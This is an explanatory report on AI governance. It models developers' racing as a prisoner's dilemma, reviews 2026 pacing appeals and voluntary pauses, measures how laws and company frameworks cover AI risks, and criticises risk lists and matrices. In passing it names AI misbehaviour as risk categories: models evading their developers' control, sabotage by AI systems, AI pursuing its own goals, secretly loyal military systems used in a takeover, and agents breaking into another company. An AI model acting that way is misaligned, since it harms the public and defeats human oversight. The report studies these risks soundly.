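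A gets 20 more points from haste whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both choose haste and end up with 10 points each when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side has miscalculated or wants to hurt anyone. By choosing haste, A gains 40 points from a better chance of winning and loses 20 from the added danger, while B loses 60. The table also leaves out everyone else, who would suffer from the disaster without a chance at the prize.

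Different numbers can change the result.

| Change to the game | A's better choice if B is cautious | A's better choice if B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Haste (70 against 50) | Haste (10 against −10) |
| The disaster costs 500 points | Caution (50 against 40) | Caution (−40 against −50) |
| Haste against a cautious rival gives only a 65% chance of being first | Caution (50 against 45) | Caution (15 against 10) |
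| Haste brings an average penalty of 25 points | Caution (50 against 45) | Caution (−10 against −15) |
| The disaster costs 500 points, and a second hasty developer raises its chance only from 10% to 12% | Caution (50 against 40) | Haste (−10 against −40) |

A regulator who catches half of all hasty developers and takes 50 points from each imposes an average penalty of 25 points, which is enough to deter haste. If the regulator catches only 30%, the average penalty is 15 points, and developers still gain by being hasty.

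In the last row, B's haste alone accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points of danger, so A's caution achieves little unless B is cautious too. Reliable evidence of B's caution would then be enough to make A cautious, unlike in the original game, where A does better by racing when B is cautious.

Verification can still help in the original game if the two sides play it repeatedly. Over ten rounds of mutual caution, each side gets 500 points. If A secretly chooses haste from the start, and B finds out after one round and is hasty from then on, A gets only 70 + 9 × 10, or 160. But if B takes seven rounds to find out, A gets 7 × 70 + 3 × 10, or 520, which is more than it would get from caution. To make cheating worse for A than caution in this example, inspectors have to catch it within six rounds.

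The threat that rivals will rush in later rounds also does not deter a developer from cheating in the last one. A developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may think it is already in the last round. Agreement therefore becomes harder if AI begins to build its own successors, because a small lead might then grow too large for anyone to close.

### How well does the game fit 2026?

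In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly capable models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what we would expect from the game, since a developer that keeps the old promise while its rivals hurry may get the worst result in the table, while one that is far ahead loses less by slowing down.

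In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the American think tank IFP, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Their request is also consistent with preferring mutual caution but doubting that one company can bring it about.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing faster AI progress and the Hugging Face breach as reasons. He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators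 would serve the same purpose as the inspectors in the repeated game, since companies could otherwise claim to be pacing themselves while they raced.

The other large developers reacted quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But an endorsement requires little of them, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down.

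On 30 November the companies appealed again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law to slow development, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. OpenAI writes that it has had to make safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the appeal, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

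A company can release models often and still test them well, so those releases don't prove that Google was careless. Amodei himself says that pacing doesn't mean stopping technical progress. A call for shared rules also isn't always a sign of a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. An agreement between A and B might make the world safer and also keep out a third competitor.

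### Developers that slowed down alone

Some developers paused alone in 2026, which none would do in the original game. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and writes that this hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began a trial rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result.

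One explanation is that these companies think a disaster would hurt them more than the first game assumed. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has good reason to think so. Amodei gives another explanation, which he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, so caution can bring a competitive advantage.

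Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks the company's record supports the strategy. The effect on recruitment is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the experience of a chief executive who benefits if people believe it.

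A pause can also serve a company's ordinary interests. The blog Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October it was delaying its next model to protect the weights from theft. Better protection reduces the danger of misuse, but it also preserves the company's lead. Outsiders can't check the original date or decide when Anthropic has done enough. The blog's author still believes there was a delay, because a false statement in a document for investors would carry legal risk.

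Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day pause hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI could reach the critical level after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day pause for each generation would delay it by 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to about 12 to 18 months, though the real delay would be shorter if companies did other necessary work during the pauses.

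The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't completely determine what developers do. They are weaker evidence that developers will slow down enough by themselves, because the longest pauses caused delays of months rather than years and the companies chose when to end each one.

### Does it matter who is ahead?

The game assumes that being first is valuable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and supplies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticises the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI will win outright. If they are right, the real situation may be closer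 to the game in which haste brings only a small advantage, and exaggerated talk of a race could be helping to keep the race going.

Others think losing would be much worse than it is in the game. Anthropic argues in a paper on scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If A would lose 100 points whenever B came first, A would gain 80 points from haste instead of 40. An average penalty of 25 would no longer make A cautious, and it would have to exceed 60 to do so.

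How much the United States would lose by slowing down therefore depends on the size of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead if China kept its pace. It seems the United States could accept one such delay, but not many. Amodei would try to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions might allow more time for caution, but China could also see them as evidence that the United States intends to win the race.

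In September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could prevent some miscalculations, for example if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese company by mistake and Washington quickly explained the error, but it would not reveal a secret training run. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urges both governments to discuss the pace of development as well, and IFP wants them to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

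Zwetsloot and Dafoe say an international agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means to monitor them, and credible punishment for violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can cooperate, at least for a while. The missile treaty was easier to monitor than an AI agreement would be, because satellites could photograph large radars and launch sites, whereas a satellite photo of a data centre doesn't reveal what the computers inside are training.

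British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. Many governments could sign such a pact without changing anything. To tell whether anyone had broken it, inspectors would need a more precise limit, such as a minimum wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

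## Do laws and company policies cover every kind of AI risk?

Lawmakers and companies have written many AI rules, but these concentrate on a few kinds of risk and barely mention others. Different kinds of risk need different measures, and often different people to take them. For example, an inspector who checks that a company waited long enough before using a new model cannot help a junior accountant whose employer has stopped training beginners.

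### Which measures suit which risks

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes existing frameworks of safeguards as fragmented, inconsistent in their terms and incomplete. The table matches some common safeguards to the kinds of risk they suit.

| Kind of risk | Suitable measures | Who can take them |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own behaviour | Testing, changes to training, checks while the system is in use | Developers, outside testers, and organisations that use the system |
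| Misuse | Limits on access, monitoring, police work | Developers, suppliers of dangerous materials, police |
| Concentrated power | Independent audits, competition law, legislative control of the armed forces | Legislatures, courts, competition authorities |
| Economic effects | Stress tests, limits on shared suppliers, taxes, support for training | Central banks, finance and labour ministries, employers |
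| Structural risk | Agreed limits and ways to verify them | Governments, with the companies they regulate |

A developer can't take all these measures alone. The developer of a hospital's triage tool could retrain the tool, but it doesn't employ the nurse who rechecks the queue. A chatbot's developer could close a fraudster's account, but the fraudster might then download an open-weight model, and only the police can make an arrest.

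When the risk is concentrated power, the developer's own leaders may be the problem. The 2026 essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* points out that no company will write binding rules about its own dominance of a market. To protect jobs, a developer could in theory refuse to sell to employers who cut trainee posts, but it would have to find out why each employer was hiring less, and those employers could buy from a competitor.

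Governments depend on developers too. A labour ministry can't retrain a model, and a regulator without access to the model has to trust the developer's own test results.

### What more than 1,000 documents cover

The largest comparison of AI rules with AI risks comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind Slattery and colleagues' repository. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the comparison's April 2026 update covers over 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, proposed laws, standards and company policies on AI.

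A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it clearly describes measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a law that sets up an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

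Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most covered subjects were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows some of the risks with the highest and lowest counts, and a few in between.

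| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable systems | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
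| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Some of the neglected risks are already here. Federal documents mention AI making jobs worse, a present concern, about as rarely as they mention AI systems with goals of their own, which is mostly a future one. A better explanation than timing is that officials write rules where they already have experience. Governments had privacy laws and computer-security offices long before ChatGPT, but they had no office for collusion between AI agents. Hung and colleagues find that coverage tends to be thin where a harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

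They also compared the documents with the judgements of 272 experts on which sectors are most vulnerable. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. Yet for each of the seven domains, fewer than 30% of the documents that discuss it mention finance.

American banks must still follow laws that apply to everyone when they use AI. AGORA leaves these laws out, and ETO's *Documentation* for the archive gives securities regulation, civil rights law and liability for injuries as examples. A bank whose software refuses loans because of race breaks the law even if no AI document mentions it. General law probably helps less with risks that are specific to AI, such as chains of failures among AI agents from different companies.

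### How far to trust the coding

CSET reports that the researchers tested five language models against six human reviewers before using Claude at this scale, but the test covered only six documents. A fuller study of the coding's accuracy is still under way, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the high count for governance failure is unreliable because the model tends to wrongly mark risks as covered when a document uses general governance language. Hung and colleagues nonetheless list governance failure, with 267 mentions, among the best-covered risks. The count for competitive dynamics may also be too high, since a document that urges America to beat China in AI doesn't necessarily discuss the dangers of racing.

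False mentions distort the counts most for rare risks. Suppose the model wrongly finds a mention in 2% of the documents that have none. About seven of the 332 mentions of security weaknesses would then be false, compared with about 14 of the 16 mentions of the devaluation of human effort. Because the known errors inflate coverage, the finding that some risks get very little attention is more reliable than the exact ranking of the most-mentioned risks.

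Hung and colleagues' appendix also mistakenly swaps the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. If the model worked from the same text, the counts for those two risks are swapped too.

A count of documents is also a poor measure of how much they require anyone to do. Hung and colleagues give a narrow clause the same weight as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that, in the whole archive, lawmakers had enacted only 43% of the texts written as binding law, while 46% were defunct. Most of the documents come from the United States, so the results can't represent the rest of the world.

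### What counts as a risk in law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Suppliers of AI for the high-risk uses in Annex III will have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights once those duties start. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

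*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's terms into a vocabulary that computers can read. It leaves out general-purpose models because the Act requires a different process for managing their risks. A triage tool built on such a model could fall under both sets of rules. The model's developer might check whether the model could help someone make weapons, and the tool's supplier might check whether the tool could harm patients. Even if hundreds of hospitals bought the tool, neither company would have an explicit duty to consider what would happen if it failed in all of them at once, although the Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include such a failure.

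American state laws on the most advanced models are much narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is about catastrophic risk. A model must threaten to "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

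- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states define catastrophic risk in virtually the same way. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Illinois will also require those developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to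 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first in the United States.

These definitions exclude some very large harms. If a shared lending model ruined fifty banks in a day, the losses could far exceed $1 billion, but bad lending is not on the list. The laws also would not cover the deaths of sixty patients in sixty hospitals over a year because of the same faulty advice.

Another Illinois law, the state's Human Rights Act, protects individuals. Since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. A single rejected applicant can complain, even if the model is small. But an employer who replaced every trainee with AI, without discriminating among them, would not break either Illinois law.

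The next table applies these laws to four harms.

| Harm | EU rules on high-risk uses | EU rules on the most capable models | State laws on catastrophic risk | Illinois employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software unfairly rejects one applicant | Covered | Not on this scale | Not covered | Covered |
| A model helps a terrorist make a virus that kills hundreds | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
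| A shared lending model ruins many banks | Covers only the people refused loans | Possibly covered, if the model is general-purpose | Not covered | Not covered |
| Employers everywhere stop hiring beginners | Not covered | Possibly covered, if the harm is large enough | Not covered | Not covered, unless they discriminate |

Only the EU's rules on the most capable models might cover the last two harms, but the accompanying Code of Practice does not list either among the risks that companies must always assess.

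Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These forms of supervision could apply to any risk, but an auditor needs something to check against. If a company has no rule about its effect on jobs or on its customers' dependence, the auditor will have nothing to report on those subjects.

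### What company frameworks measure

Much of what an auditor can check at the largest developers comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and call for stronger safeguards if the company's tests show that a new model has reached one.

| Framework | Risks with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
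| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

The risk categories in company policies may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. Crossing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company will pause, since Anthropic no longer promises to do so in every case where its safeguards fall short.

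None of the three has a threshold for lost jobs, the number of banks that depend on one model, the developer's share of the market, workers' loss of skills, or damage to the environment. DeepMind's category for manipulation comes closest to covering a systemic effect, because a model that changed beliefs on a large scale could affect a whole society. The thresholds for automated research are also somewhat relevant to structural risk, since faster research could make a race harder to control.

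Capability thresholds are a poor way to detect most systemic effects, because a lending model would get the same test score whether one bank used it or a hundred did.

OpenAI's framework also excludes gradual harm that can be undone. The company tracks a risk closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. A slow decline in entry-level jobs might not qualify, because it is not sudden and a government might be able to reverse it. These criteria are reasonable for deciding whether to release an upcoming model, but they would be a poor guide to which risks a government should worry about.

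State laws partly adopt developers' own choices. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must publish a framework that addresses the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic abilities. Each developer therefore decides, within the law's definition, how dangerous a model's abilities must be to count as catastrophic.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares laws and company frameworks by scoring 21 policies on 29 risks, from 0 if a policy doesn't mention the risk to 3 if it has provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64.

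| Policy | Alignment and control | Security and conflict | Economic and systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 | 0.5 | Not given in the essay |

The companies' frameworks cover the dangers closest to their own engineering in more detail than the EU's law does, but they contain almost nothing about the economy. None of them scored a 3. Only 2% of all scores, about a dozen, were 3s, and almost all of those were for the EU AI Act and another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

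One person chose the policies and assigned the scores, so small differences mean little. Like the AGORA archive, the essay leaves out most general law. DeepMind's framework scores zero on economic risks, so it is no evidence that anyone has those risks under control. Competition authorities and unemployment insurance, which existed before AI, may still cover some of them.

### The case for narrow rules

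When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed with the legislature on changes that brought the law into line with California's.

Her objection has practical force. An auditor can check whether a company published its framework, tested a model before release and reported an incident on time. If the law instead banned the company from harming the labour market, the auditor would have to work out how many missing jobs were due to one model. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers haven't been able to do that for AI as a whole. A court would be unlikely to fine a company on that basis, and the public might think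 the law protected them when it didn't.

The Digital Services Act offers some evidence for this view. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess broad risks, including effects on elections and public health. But the first fine under the law, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, was for more specific failures, including the misleading use of blue ticks and poor access to its records of advertisements.

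Narrow rules can still miss the risks they are meant to address. A rule based on the number of calculations used in training is easy to state, but a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations and avoid the rule. Lawmakers may also be slow to adjust a rule. Hung and colleagues found federal measures that took up to 664 days to go from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

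A company may also break a rule even when someone can check whether it complies. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue.

The case for narrow rules is strongest for duties on developers, but it doesn't justify leaving systemic effects unregulated, because other organisations can measure some of them. For example, a financial regulator could forbid any one model from making lending decisions for more than ten of a country's 100 banks. This rule would be about as easy to check as a limit on calculations, and would make half the banks much less likely to fail together.

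Effects on jobs are harder for laws and policies to cover. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* suggests that employers should have to report AI-related changes in their workforce above a certain size, much as banks report large loans to a single borrower. New York took a small step in this direction in March 2025, when it began asking employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. But an employer can simply answer no, and an accounting firm that uses AI instead of hiring juniors has no layoffs to report.

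## Why is a single list of AI risks inadequate, and what can be said for one?

A list of AI risks could include both an engineered virus and the trainee jobs that an accounting firm no longer offers. A minister could not tell from the names alone which harm has already begun, who could prevent it, or whether anyone could identify the victims. The three distinctions supply much of that information: how far off the harm is, whether it comes from the system or from the power it gives people, and whether it is direct or systemic. Each distinction has two options, which makes eight combinations.

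### Eight cells, and cases that need two

| When | Source | Effect | Case | Other cell that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | System | Direct | A triage tool under-rates an urgent patient | None |
| Near | System | Systemic | A fault in a shared lending model ruins many banks | None |
| Near | People | Direct | Fraudsters use deepfake videos to take immigrants' savings | None |
| Near | People | Systemic | A government identifies protesters by facial recognition, and other people stop protesting | Near, people, direct |
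| Later | System | Direct | A future system prescribes a fatal dose to one patient | None |
| Later | System | Systemic | AI systems that run an economy raise output and cause ruinous pollution | Later, people, systemic |
| Later | People | Direct | A terrorist group releases a virus that it made with AI's help | Later, people, systemic |
| Later | People | Systemic | The head of an AI project takes over a country with secretly loyal military systems | Later, system, systemic |

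Four of the eight cases fit two cells. The surveillance directly harms the protesters the police arrest, and it also changes how everyone else behaves. The virus has particular victims, but it could also overwhelm a country's hospitals.

The pollution example comes from *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which discusses how separate AI harms could combine into a catastrophe. The harm came from people if the country's leaders wanted output at any cost, but from a system that pursued its measure too well if they wanted a better life for their citizens and used output as a rough measure of it.

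Some harms fit none of the cells. For example, when employers stop hiring beginners, nobody has to mean any harm, and the AI may do exactly what they ask. The same is true of some races between countries. Adding "neither" as a third answer about the source would make twelve cells and include these harms.

### What a column of names leaves out

Suppose a busy official reduces the table to a column of names and groups the triage error and the fatal prescription as "medical errors". The shorter list no longer shows that the hospital has records of triage errors to learn from, but none from the system that would write the fatal prescription, because that system doesn't exist yet.

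One name can also cover harms from different sources. "Cyberattacks" would include the espionage campaign of 2025 and the Hugging Face breach. Closing the attackers' accounts made sense in the first case but would not have in the second, where the account holders were OpenAI's own staff.

"Loss of control" also covers two risks that call for different responses. Chin describes a sudden loss as the work of one very capable AI agent, and a gradual loss as the result of many agents and people affecting one another. To prevent a sudden loss, Chin would mainly halt development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A halt is much harder to justify against a gradual loss, because the abilities that displace workers are the ones people want. Most of the work would instead come later, in managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

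A list may mix harms with their causes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) criticises catalogues for putting "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Only the discriminatory outcomes are a harm. Biased data can cause them, and a lack of team diversity may explain why nobody noticed the problem. A company with one unfair hiring tool could tick all three entries and count one problem three times.

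### Three risks and three rankings

Ranking the risks by importance is also difficult because the order depends on the criterion. This would be true, for example, of a list containing a common kind of fraud, a rare engineered epidemic, and an attack that requires better AI than anyone has today.

| Risk | Chance each year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm each year | Chance of happening at least once in ten years |
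|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 units | 9 units | Almost 100% |
| B | 0.5% | 10,000 units | 50 units | 5% |
| C | None for five years, then 20% | 100 units | None for five years, then 20 units | 67% |

A is the most likely, and B has the largest expected harm. C may be the most urgent, because its countermeasure takes six years to build. If work starts today, people will be unprotected from C for one year, with an expected harm of 20 units. If work starts only when C becomes possible, they will be unprotected for six years, with an expected harm of 120 units.

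"Urgent" also needs a definition. If a quick and complete countermeasure against B existed, each year's delay in using it would lead to a loss of 50 units, compared with 20 for a year's delay on C.

Political incentives could produce yet another ranking. A minister who ignored B for a four-year term would have a 98% chance of seeing no epidemic. C could not happen before the next election, so fraud would look to the minister like the only real problem.

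The order also depends on how finely someone divides the risks. If an expert split B into ten equally likely diseases, each would have an expected harm of 5 units and all ten would rank below A, even though the total danger from epidemics would be the same. These comparisons also assume a common unit of harm, so someone has already decided how many cases of lost savings are as bad as one death.

In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), for example, "adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the sharpest rise of any risk. But in a separate ranking of the risks that respondents selected for 2026 itself, AI came 8th, with 4% of respondents choosing it.

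AI ranked 8th for this year but 30th over two years, probably because the rankings used different methods. In a ranking based on what each person selects, a few worried people can move a risk up, while a ranking based on severity scores reflects everyone's opinion of every risk. Misinformation and cyber insecurity also have their own entries, in 2nd and 6th place over two years, so respondents worried about AI-generated lies or AI-assisted hacking may have registered their concern there. A headline could truthfully describe AI as the world's 5th, 8th or 30th most serious risk, depending on which ranking it used.

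### What a risk matrix does to the same three risks

Many organisations don't have exact figures, so they use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK's National Risk Register, which helps guide government decisions, includes one. The register has five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25% (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021).

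Suppose an office uses those bands and adds five bands for severity: below 10 units, 10–99, 100–999, 1,000–9,999, and 10,000 or more. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 on each scale, and treats C as if it had already become possible.

| Risk | Likelihood score | Severity score | Scores multiplied | Scores added | Expected harm each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 9 units |
| B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 50 units |
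| C | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 20 units |

If the office multiplies the scores, C comes first and A ties with B, although B's expected harm is more than five times A's. If it adds them, all three tie.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices and concludes that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Two users may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to judge how severe an uncertain outcome is.

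Matrices can be "worse than useless", in Cox's words, when the likelier risks tend to be the milder ones. A simple matrix might have only two bands on each axis, with any chance below 50% rated low and any harm below 50 units rated mild. The next table shows how this matrix could rate three other risks.

| Chance and harm | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of 35 units | Low priority, because both are low | 14 units |
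| 60% chance of 15 units | Medium priority, because the chance is high | 9 units |
| 10% chance of 65 units | Medium priority, because the harm is high | 6.5 units |

The risk with the lowest rating has the largest expected harm, and choosing a priority by coin toss would do better on average than following the ratings. Many AI risks may follow this pattern, since fraud with AI is common while an epidemic engineered with AI has not happened.

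Part of the problem is how people read a matrix. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, they randomly assigned participants to see invented flood risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short text. The matrices were not always better than the text. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, where the researchers worked, reports that people got only 7 of 18 comparisons right with one kind of matrix and 11 with another. The participants were members of the public, so professional risk managers might do better.

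Labels that grow in proportion to the quantities they represent also helped. In the UK register, each likelihood band is about five times the one before, so 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 are more informative labels than 1 to 5. Multiplying these by severity labels of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gives 6,250 for A, 50,000 for B and 12,500 for C. B now ranks first and A last, which matches their expected harm.

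Better labels therefore fix much of the problem in this example. But two risks in the same cell still rank equally, even when one is many times larger than the other, and the improved matrix can't show that C's countermeasure takes six years.

### Two risks that happen together

Lists and matrices usually treat each risk separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that a cyberattack cuts off a city's power, and a 10% chance that its hospitals' computers fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If a power cut raises the chance of computer failure to 50%, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The list would show 10% for each risk in either case.

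| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 81% | 85% |
| Exactly one happens | 18% | 10% |
| Both happen | 1% | 5% |

The city is slightly more likely to have a trouble-free year when the risks are linked, but five times as likely to have both emergencies. Suppose either emergency alone does 100 units of harm, and both together do 1,000 because hospitals can't treat the people hurt in the blackout. The expected harm is 28 units if the risks are independent and 60 if they are linked. An official who added up the entries on the list would get 20.

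The city also needs to know why the risks are linked. If power cuts cause computer failures, protecting the power supply also protects the hospitals. But if the same attackers tend to target both the power supply and the computers, better generators may do little to protect the computers.

Bales applies this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole. In a polycrisis, several crises interact and do more damage together than they would separately. His argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interactions will make matters much worse, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that many people and institutions continue to hold power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the argument therefore doesn't start with a superintelligent machine seizing control.

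He supports the second claim by arguing that some harms leave society less able to deal with others, and he describes four ways this could happen.

| What AI weakens | How | Effect on other harms |
|---|---|---|
| The social contract | Unemployment and inequality turn people against the elite | Unrest leaves the government less able to act |
| Spare capacity | Repeated attacks and accidents use up staff and money | Little is left for the next emergency |
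| The elite's reasons to act | Private hospitals and gated communities protect the rich | The people with the most power notice less and do less |
| Shared knowledge | Disinformation and rapid change leave people confused and distrustful | They can't agree on what the problem is |

Bales's example of exhausted capacity is COVID-19, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little room for anything else. Inequality might connect even more risks, since it ranked first in the World Economic Forum's survey as the most interconnected global risk of the next decade.

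Harms could also feed back on one another. For instance, disinformation might disrupt the economy and cost people their jobs, which might make them more open to disinformation. Suppose the first round does 100 units of harm. The total approaches 200 if each round does half as much harm as the one before, and 1,000 if each does 90% as much. Bales rightly worries most about loops that fade slowly or not at all.

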